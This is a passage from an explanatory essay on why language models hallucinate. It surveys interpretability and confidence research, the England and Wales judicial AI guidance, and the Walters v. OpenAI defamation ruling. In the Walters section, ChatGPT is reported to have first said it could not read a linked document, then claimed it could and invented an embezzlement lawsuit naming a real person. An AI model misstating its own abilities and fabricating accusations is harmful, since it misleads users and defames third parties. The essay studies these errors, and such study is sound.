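To separate self-knowledge from a general sense of which questions are hard, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. They retrained each whole model to predict its own success. Each model then predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small, so they may have learned mostly which questions are hard. The experiment shows that a model can learn to monitor itself to some degree, but it is weak evidence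 that a model does so without such training, or that self-monitoring changes what it writes.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in models not trained to predict their own success. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models with two billion and nine billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

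They read the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a sum of a few simpler parts:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations at one token, each d is a fixed direction, each a is how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Nearly all the a's are zero on any one token. Researchers call these parts features, and a feature is often active on a recognisable kind of text.

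For each feature, the researchers took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They calculated this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and kept the features whose lowest score across the four was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for basketball players. The best features worked for all four types and were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and even the misspelling "Michael Joordan". This is good evidence of monitoring, at least for names, though the "known" and "unknown" labels are rough because a model can guess a fact about someone it has barely encountered.

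For 100 questions about unknown names, the researchers next added the direction of a chosen feature, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used randomly chosen features as a comparison. With the "unknown" feature turned up, the two-billion-parameter model declined to answer nearly every time. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the "unknown" direction. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

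So the signal passes the control test too. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some attention components in later layers fetch facts from the position of the name, and turning up the "unknown" feature made them attend to the name less. The autoencoder learned its features from the model before post-training, but they still affected refusals in the chat model. Post-training apparently taught the chat model to decline by using a signal that pretraining had already produced.

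These results call for caution because the added direction was about twice as large as the activations it was added to, far outside normal operation, and because the effects were smaller in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also had little influence on the model's answers about itself. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, Gemma leaned towards "Yes" even for unfamiliar names, and changing the features changed this answer only slightly.

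### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product. They gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, so the model had produced a plausible sport. When they asked the same thing in the chat format, the output was an apology and a statement that the model could find no sports figure of that name.

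The researchers traced the second reply and found a group of features for declining to answer, which they labelled "can't answer". The chat format itself activates these features, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model answer "Basketball". When the researchers turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

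This arrangement can go wrong, as one of the researchers' examples shows. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. They then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, and the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

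An example with invented numbers shows the difference. In it, k is how strongly the model recognises a name, R = 3 − k is the strength of the "can't answer" features, and the model declines whenever R is above 1.

- For Jordan, k = 3 and R = 0, so the model answers, and it has the fact it needs.
- For Batson, k = 0 and R = 3, so the model declines.
- For Karpathy, k = 2.2 and R = 0.8, so the model answers, although it has no paper of his to give.

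In the third case, the model recognises the person but does not have the answer. Once it has started to answer, it writes the most plausible title, such as that of a famous paper on the right subject. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the activations. Known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, equivalent to lowering k to 1.5 in the calculation, the model declined to answer.

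In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues call these mechanisms primitive "metacognitive" circuits, and metacognition is the ability that Behm denied. But they needed strong interventions, and some failed. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The Karpathy error also resembles the errors in *Jarrus*. A model that recognises the name of a real case may go on to describe a holding it has not stored, filling in something plausible. This would explain why ChatGPT cited real cases and misdescribed them, but it is a guess, because the experiment used a paper title and a different company's model. If the guess is right, the model's error is much like that of the hurried reader in Behm's July warning, who recognises a case's name and trusts the quotation.

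### Errors that look like recall

One bad paper title shows that a familiar name can mislead a model, but not how often this happens. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured this in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 factual prompts, such as asking for the city where someone was born. The paper divided the wrong answers into two groups by how much each depended on the person or thing in the question.

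To measure this, they blocked attention from the tokens of the name to the tokens after it, then recorded how far the model's probabilities for the next word shifted. A large shift means that the answer came from something the model associates with the name. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. If the model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error is probably associated, because his name and the city often occur together. (Their example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually taught there, which makes their point about association rather well.)

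They then tested how well different methods could tell each group of LLaMA's errors from its correct answers:

| What the method reads | AUC, unassociated errors | AUC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

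Unassociated errors are easy to detect because the model has little to draw on. The model was as confident in associated errors as in its correct answers, so the probability it assigned to an answer was no better than a coin toss at telling the two apart. Cheang and colleagues concluded that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

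Training the model to refuse had the same weakness. After the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse using 1,000 unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones, but only 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. The last two rates are similar, as one would expect if the model could not tell associated errors from correct answers. Even training on associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

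This result follows partly from the definition of associated errors. They depend on the name as heavily as correct answers do, so a method that reads attention to the name was bound to struggle. The definition hindered the activations at the last token less, but they still reached only 0.69. That is clearly above chance, so "can't tell them apart" slightly exaggerates the result.

Associated errors also made up only 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers overall. Their share was about 1% for the third of names with the fewest Wikipedia page views and about 29% for the third with the most. A model's self-assessment therefore works best on obscure names, and the errors it misses concern people and things that users are more likely to ask about.

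*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) found another complication. The researchers trained probes to detect hallucinations in 12 models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on four sets of questions. They then blocked attention from the key words of each question and checked whether the probe's classification changed. For some answers it did, so the probe relied on the link between question and answer. For others, the classification stayed the same even when the researchers gave the model only its own answer, without the question.

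Answers of the first kind were more often correct and tended to concern popular subjects, while the second kind was more common for obscure ones. So when the model knows about the subject, a probe seems to detect whether the answer fits what the model has stored about the question. When it doesn't, the probe relies on the answer itself, perhaps on how a guess looks. This second signal can help detect errors, but using it is more like judging someone else's writing than checking one's own memory.

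Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier that could identify from the model's activations which of the two kinds of evidence applied. They call this "self-awareness", which is an overstatement because the classifier made the distinction, and they did not show that the model uses this distinction when deciding whether to answer.

### Confidence and abstention in larger models

Most of the models discussed so far are small, and researchers made large changes to their activations. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) used larger models and gentler interventions. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult four-option factual questions.

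They first recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, and fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the earlier confidence. Without the term for question difficulty that they also included, it is

P(abstain) = sigmoid(β₀ + β₁ × confidence)

Suppose β₀ = 4 and β₁ = −10. A model then abstains 88% of the time when its confidence is 0.2, 50% of the time at 0.4, and 12% of the time at 0.6. In the actual results, confidence mattered about ten times as much as the alternatives tested, such as the question's topic or how easily relevant documents could be found. This addresses the worry that a model only recognises the type of question people usually decline.

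For Gemma, they also changed the confidence signal directly. They took the average activations for 25 high-confidence answers and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence answers. They then added the resulting direction to Gemma's activations to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence. Gemma abstained less when they raised confidence and more when they lowered it. The changes were between 1.5% and 6% of the size of the activations, compared with about 200% in the experiments on known names, so this experiment is better evidence about how a model normally works.

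The experiment still has weaknesses. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence examples by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the direction may include a preference for the fifth option. They tested for this statistically and concluded that confidence accounted for the main effect. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, so a model may have abstained because it judged the options wrong rather than because it recognized that it didn't know the answer. Not every model makes much use of this ability, either. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

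To test a simple form of introspection, the researchers also showed each model its own answer in a separate step and asked how confident it was, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These reports were worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when the model would abstain, even after taking those probabilities into account. A model's stated confidence is therefore informative, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. A lawyer who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" gets this stated confidence rather than the more accurate output probabilities.

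In a July 2026 follow-up, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues examined what the confidence signal measures. They gave four models that can process images a memory task and simple visual choices, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast, and measured the gap between the scores for the two possible answers. If this gap reflects the evidence the model has extracted, then as the pictures get easier it should grow on correct answers and shrink on errors, since only a narrow misreading can produce a mistake on an easy picture. They found this pattern in all four models, including one reasoning model. When the models could abstain, they withheld the answers with small gaps, and accuracy on the rest rose to almost 100%.

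The pattern disappeared on complicated visual reasoning tasks, although the gap still helped predict which answers were correct. Describing what a court decided is probably more like those tasks than like comparing two patches, so we can infer little about legal work from the near-perfect abstention in the simple tasks.

### From self-assessment to a reasonable inquiry

Behm's sentence is wrong as a general statement. Several models compute a signal of whether they recognise a name or have an answer, and changing the signal changes whether they answer. This is metacognition in the limited sense of monitoring and control. The signal mostly measures how readily the model retrieves something. It fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing, as with Karpathy, and when a strong association leads to the wrong fact, as with Obama and Chicago.

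Her argument about Rule 11 is stronger, though for a different reason. A confidence signal summarises what a model has already stored, whereas a reasonable inquiry requires checking a source outside one's own memory, in this case the opinion itself. A lawyer who is 99% sure of a holding still has to read the case, and the court will not excuse a mistake because the lawyer felt sure. Even a lawyer who is bad at judging their own knowledge can comply by checking every citation. Good self-assessment helps a person decide where to look harder, but it does not replace the inquiry that the rule requires.

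Retrieval can find some of the relevant sources, and a model's confidence can respond to them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models' predicted probability of knowing an answer rose when the prompt included a relevant source. But none of these experiments tested whether a model can distinguish reporting a holding from stretching it, the distinction Behm cared about in *Jarrus*.

Even a model that could assess its own thinking would not be the one certifying the document. In August 2026 a federal judge in Flint, Michigan, ordered a lawyer to explain why he should not be sanctioned for apparently misrepresenting several holdings, possibly after using AI. The judge withdrew the order because the lawyer had responded appropriately, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Declines To Impose Sanctions Against Attorney In Coverage Dispute* (2026).

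## The English judges' guidance that blames training data

Judge Behm explained chatbot errors by what she thought models could not do, whereas the official AI guidance for judges in England and Wales explains them mainly by the data that models learn from. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued this guidance on 8 October 2025. It had published a first version in December 2023, and the version that replaced it gave more detail on misinformation, bias and the quality of datasets, according to the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. The October 2025 text was still the latest a year later, when the judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* came out.

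The guidance's glossary lists possible causes of hallucination: "insufficient training data", "the model's statistical nature", "incorrect assumptions made by the model" and biases in the training data. Elsewhere the judiciary writes that a chatbot predicts the most likely combination of words from the "documents and data that it holds as source information". It warns that the underlying datasets may contain misinformation, or be selective or out of date.

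Google Cloud's *What are AI hallucinations?*, an undated page for business customers, contains almost the same definition but doesn't mention the model's statistical nature. It is unclear which text came first. Google's page covers AI models of every kind, and one of its examples is a system that learns to recognise cancer from medical images. If the images include no healthy tissue, the system may label healthy tissue as cancer. Missing data explains that error well, but it less obviously explains why a chatbot invents a court case.

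The American Bar Association, a professional body for US lawyers, gave a similar account in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It warned that limited, outdated or biased training data can make a tool's results unreliable. It added that these tools cannot understand the text they generate, and so may combine accurate information into something false. This explanation improves on the English list because it allows for errors from good data. But the tool would also lack understanding when it answers correctly, so the explanation cannot account for which answers go wrong.

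The English guidance cites no experiment for any of its four causes, so the list is a folk theory. Researchers have tested most of it and found good evidence for some of it.

### Falsehoods copied from the training text

Data causes errors most simply when a model repeats a falsehood that people have written. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones from the same family, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. Imitation would explain this, because a larger model imitates its training text more closely. The researchers picked many of the questions because GPT-3 had failed them, so the 58%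 does not measure how truthful the model is in general.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues from theory that no amount of additional text of the same quality would remove such errors, because the expected error rate stays above a minimum if a fixed share of the training data is false. The argument relies on pretraining teaching true and false associations alike, though the flat-Earth example showed that a model can still compute something that marks a popular falsehood as false. Developers can also correct well-known misconceptions in post-training, so copying probably explains fewer of the errors in today's chatbots than it did in GPT-3.

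It also explains little about the errors that trouble courts most. A chatbot that invents a case usually cannot have copied it, because nobody had written about the case before. (The exception is a fake citation that has already spread, for instance through a published court filing.)

The guidance gives a better example of biased data when it warns that chatbots' "view" of the law often rests heavily on US and historic law. A judge who asks about English law might then get an accurate statement of American law. Every document behind that answer could be correct, and the error would come from training data with too much American law relative to English law.

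### Facts that appear too rarely

The evidence for scarce data is stronger. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics had millions of published works and the narrowest fewer than 50. An automated system looked up each reference and scored it between 0 and 1, with deductions for details that contradicted the real publication. For the 16 models in the main analysis, which had between one billion and 405 billion weights, they fitted the formula

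quality = sigmoid(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights in the model. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The other three letters are constants fitted to the results. Together, P and S accounted for 60% of the variation in quality, and for 74% to 94% within a single family of models.

Because the formula uses logarithms, extra data bring diminishing returns. A tenfold increase in works on a topic was associated with a rise of about 0.08 in quality, whether from 100 works to 1,000 or from one million to ten million. Within the Llama family, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.22. However, the number of works is a rough proxy for the training data, and a topic with more works also has more facts to learn.

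Legal questions seem to follow the same pattern. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reports that older models hallucinated least about US Supreme Court cases, more about federal appeals court cases and most about district court cases. The models also did better on appeals courts that lawyers commonly regard as influential. This fits the guidance's first cause, because people write more about influential courts, but the courts also differ in other ways.

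*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), by contrast, found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a medical concept was and how often models hallucinated its code when matching terms to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. However, the researchers counted concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which may not reflect how common those concepts are in the models' training data. The codes are also arbitrary numbers, and a model may have seen a disease discussed thousands of times but rarely seen its code. The result is still a reason not to assume that models are reliable on familiar subjects.

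### Facts a model stores but fails to recall

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that pretraining would lead to errors even with perfect data. The guidance's phrase "the model's statistical nature" may refer to something like this, but, like NIST's explanation, it applies to right answers as well as wrong ones. Explaining how a model can get a fact wrong after learning it requires tracing what happens inside the model during recall.

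*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two older open models recall facts. For example, a model should continue the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

1. In the early layers, attention brings the parts of the name together, so the activations at "Music" come to represent the company Beats Music.
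2. The feed-forward components, which work on each position separately, add associations to that position. These may include Apple, headphones and streaming.
3. Attention carries the relation "owned by" to the final position, where the model will predict the next word.
4. In later layers, attention at the final position picks out the association that fits the relation. This raises the score for "Apple".

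This process is nothing like looking up a document, so the guidance's phrase about documents that a model "holds as source information" fits only products with retrieval. Someone who pictures a store of documents will assume that an error means a document is missing or wrong.

Recall can fail in step 2 because the model never stored the fact, or because other facts drown it out. Smith and colleagues suggest how the second might happen. A model has to store more facts than it has separate directions in its activations, so the directions overlap and each fact picks up interference from others. In their simplified account, a fact comes through if

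s > 1/√N

where s is the strength of the stored fact and N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. If N is 100, the threshold is 0.1, so a fact with a strength of 0.3 comes through and one with a strength of 0.05 does not. If N is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01 and both come through. Repetition in the training data strengthens a fact, and a larger model lowers the threshold. Smith and colleagues did not measure this inside their models. They offer it as an account that fits the results.

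Recall can also fail in step 4, when the model has stored the fact but the question does not bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure how often this happens by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text, two in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

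By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models could generate intermediate text before answering, known as "thinking", the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but not directly recalled, and far fewer of those it had not stored.

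Models missed rare facts mostly because they failed to recall what they had stored. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Models also had more trouble with questions that reversed the order of the original text. When they could choose from a list, they did at least about as well on these as on direct questions, so they had apparently stored the information but failed to recall it.

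The gap between storage and recall is partly due to the definitions, because one success out of two is easier than four out of four. The text before the missing fact could also help a model guess. Developers probably train heavily on Wikipedia, so we can't assume that models have stored 95% of English county court decisions. Still, the improvement from thinking is hard to explain if the facts were missing.

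Interference also makes the guidance's vaguest cause, "incorrect assumptions made by the model", somewhat more specific. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the model follows a frequent association instead of what the prompt asks. Its formula multiplies how often a name appears by how often the topic appears with that name. Suppose that, of 100 mentions of two similarly named cases, 90 concern the famous one, and half of these discuss liability. The other ten concern the obscure one, and all of them discuss liability. The famous case scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the obscure one 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the shortcut favours the famous case even when the user has typed the other's name. "Interference" is a better term for this than "incorrect assumption" because it lets us predict which wrong answer the model will give.

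### Training a model on new facts

If a model lacks a fact, the obvious remedy is to train it on that fact. This can cause errors of its own. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with varied prompts. If it never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The results fitted a simple equation:

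accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set consisting of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the share consisting of unknown facts that it has learned to answer. The equation gives an accuracy of 44.2% if the model fully learns a set of only known facts, and 36.4% if it fully learns a set in which half the facts are unknown.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so the researchers could avoid most of the damage by stopping early or by removing the unknown facts. When they trained the model for a long time on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the questions it had originally known best was 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on facts it already knew well.

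A common explanation was that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the fact. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this against the idea that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught models invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random labels such as "Loc_fcfb42". Both kinds of fact teach a model to answer about things it did not know, so the common explanation predicts similar damage from each. But only the realistic names caused much forgetting. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, whereas even a million facts with random labels did almost no harm. This is good evidence for interference, at least in models with up to eight billion weights.

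The researchers also retrained parts of a model separately. The model learned 94% of the new facts when they changed only the feed-forward components, and 1% when they changed only attention. This fits the account of recall above, in which the feed-forward components supply the associations. Training only attention also left most old facts intact, which is useful for developers who want to change how a model answers without teaching it anything new.

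For developers who want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities. It cut the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to two, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier researchers also saw fine-tuning make newly learned answers more probable in unrelated contexts. So a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on this year's judgments could make it less accurate about last year's, even if every new judgment is accurate.

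### What a chatbot remembers

The judiciary also warns that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and can use the information to answer other people. This warning merges three things that work differently.

The context window is the text a model can read while it produces an answer, including the current conversation. The software resends the conversation with every new message, and the model's weights don't change. Once the conversation ends, the model itself retains nothing from it.

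Product memory is a feature of the software around the model that saves notes or old chats from a user's account and adds them to that user's later prompts. This is a form of retrieval, though it may make the chatbot seem to have learned something about the user. It does not normally put one person's information into another person's prompts.

Training on user chats is different because it changes the weights. A company collects conversations and trains a later model on them. This is how one user's question could become part of an answer to someone else, but it takes a new round of training and the result is uncertain. In their review of earlier research, Smith and colleagues note that models memorise a passage more readily when it appears many times in the training data, and that larger models memorise more. A detail that a judge types once is therefore unlikely to appear in a later model's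 answer, though it could.

The guidance tells judges to turn off chat history where they can, because this should prevent their conversations from being used for training and lead to their deletion after 30 days. That matches a setting OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in 2023, which controlled both history and training. OpenAI later separated the two, so a judge who relies on this advice should check what each setting does.

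The main instruction, to enter nothing confidential, is sound whether or not a model learns from the text. The company still receives the text and may store it. Staff might read it, or a security failure might expose it.

### Which cause predicts which error

An invented example helps tell the causes apart. Suppose that in *Harrow v Pell*, a rarely cited case, a county court held a landlord liable for a loose stair although the tenant had complained only by telephone. In a much better-known case, *Harrow v Bell*, the court held that a complaint must be in writing. A judge asks a chatbot that cannot look up documents what *Harrow v Pell* decided.

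| Cause of the error | What the chatbot would probably answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never stored the holding | It declines, or gives a typical landlord ruling that may change from one attempt to the next | Supplying the judgment, or training the model to abstain |
| The training text misreports the case | The same wrong holding nearly every time | Supplying the judgment, or correcting the training text |
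| The model stored the holding but cannot recall it | A wrong answer, though it picks the right holding from a list | Thinking before answering, or a question closer to the original text |
| The better-known case interferes | The rule from *Harrow v Bell* | Supplying the judgment and checking the answer against it |
| Later training damaged the fact | A wrong answer where an older version was right | Self-distillation, or leaving new facts out of fine-tuning |
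| The software sampled an unlikely word | Usually the right holding, occasionally a wrong one | Always choosing the most probable word |

These are predictions, and a real error may have several causes at once. For a case this obscure, the explanation in the first row is the most likely. Copying is less likely because few people have written about the case, so there are few mistakes to copy. It would better explain errors about a famous case that textbooks often oversimplify.

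"Better data" can remedy the errors in the first two rows, but it is only limited help for cases that the training text barely mentions. Removing false statements does nothing for those cases, and adding one accurate copy of a judgment may not help much either, given how slowly quality rose with extra works in the reference experiment. In the other four rows, the training data may already be accurate, and the remedy is to change how developers train the model, how it answers, or what text the user gives it.

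Giving the chatbot the judgment helps with most of these causes because the model can then read the holding instead of recalling it, but a strong association can sometimes override what the prompt contains. The position statement requires judges to verify every AI output, which makes sense whatever the cause of an error.

Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the statement also limits judges to approved tools with web access disabled. Such a tool cannot search the web for *Harrow v Pell*, so the judge has to provide the text unless the tool has another source of case law. Many of the uses the judiciary has piloted, such as summarising documents and building chronologies, start from material the judge supplies, so gaps in the training data matter much less for them than for legal research.

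## The Georgia ruling that knowing a chatbot errs is not negligence

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The court had to decide what a company owes to a person its chatbot makes errors about. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes a description of the case as the first in which someone sued an AI developer for defamation over hallucinated output.

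Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. ChatGPT gave a journalist a description of a lawsuit that accused Walters, as treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation, of embezzling money from the gun rights group. The lawsuit and the accusation did not exist, and Walters was not the group's treasurer.

### The chat and the warnings

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, sat on the foundation's board. On 3 May 2023 he pasted into ChatGPT sections of a complaint that the foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then opened a new chat and supplied only the complaint's web address. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what followed. ChatGPT first replied with an apology and a statement that it had no internet access and could not read documents.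 Riehl entered the address again and got a summary of a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he asked whether ChatGPT could read the document, it answered yes and named Walters as the defendant.

Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no internet connection and limited information about events after 2021. It could not read the complaint and could not have learned about it in training. The only correct reply was to decline, as ChatGPT had done at first. The next day Riehl and Walters both entered the same words, and neither could reproduce the story, as one would expect if the software had sampled one of many plausible lawsuits.

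OpenAI warned users about errors when they signed up or logged in, and again in a line below the text box. Its terms of use, quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, attributed errors to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". Riehl had received "flat-out fictional" answers before. He looked for other reports of the case and called the foundation's head. Within about an hour and a half he knew the story was false, and he never published it.

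### The three grounds for judgment

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises Cason's three independent reasons for ruling against Walters. First, Cason found that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating actual facts. Second, Walters had not shown fault. Third, he could not recover damages. He had testified that the output did not harm him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages.

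The reasoning about fault depends on three legal terms. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In a defamation case, that is the care a publisher with the profession's usual skill and experience would take. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm no matter how careful it was. Actual malice, which public figures such as Walters must prove, means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or probably false.

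Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason wrote that such a rule "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. She reasoned that any developer operating a language model would then be liable for its mistakes, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

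The judge held that knowing a product can err does not by itself prove negligence. Walters had to show what a reasonable developer would have done and that OpenAI had not done it. He offered no evidence of either and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading.

The court assumed that some errors will remain whatever a developer does. White had called it "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a model might err. The holding does not depend on this assumption. A hospital knows that its surgeons sometimes make mistakes, but a patient who sues it for negligence still has to identify what it did wrong, whether or not perfect surgery is possible. But Cason's worry that no developer could operate a model would be much weaker if developers could prevent most errors cheaply.

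A New York University law clinic that supported neither side proposed a way to bring in such evidence in its brief to the court (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*). It suggested borrowing a test from the law on defective products, which would require the plaintiff to name an alternative design that was technically feasible and marketable at the time and would have made the product safer.

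In Walters's case, one possible alternative was software that detects a web address in a prompt and, if the model cannot open it, makes the product decline to describe the page. It is hard to know how well this would have worked in 2023, but ChatGPT's first reply shows that it could respond correctly. Under this test, the cause of the error matters a great deal because it determines which alternatives would have helped.

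### Whether errors are inevitable

NIST seems to agree with White when it calls confabulation a natural result of how generative models are designed. But a natural result is not necessarily unavoidable, and NIST recommends ways to manage the risk. Its definition of confabulation also covers output that contradicts an earlier statement in the same conversation. Riehl's chat fits this definition well, since ChatGPT first said it could not read the document and then claimed that it could.

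Some researchers have tried to prove that errors are unavoidable, and Musser and colleagues cited one such paper, *Hallucination Is Inevitable*, to the court. The result most relevant to invented facts about people is in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In September 2025, four months after the ruling, they and two colleagues published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which extends the result to cover prompts, as well as models that can answer "I don't know". Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how people explain these errors.

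The argument links writing true statements to recognising them. It uses a hypothetical test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements.

1. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the false statements. There are 0.1 × E of them, each with a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes.
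2. Suppose it also rejects 10% of the true statements. If the model imitates its training text well, about 10% of its own output will also fall below the cut-off. True statements can fill very little of this 10%, because there are few of them compared with E and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of it must be false.
3. The model therefore writes false statements at least almost 20% of the time, although it sorted only 10% of the test wrongly.

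The general formula is

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the cut-off. It is a weak measure of calibration. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down. For a question about one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is only about 0.005.

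Birthdays are useful for the theory because they follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict another, so a model that has never seen a particular birthday can only guess it or abstain. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

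The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is a little lower:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

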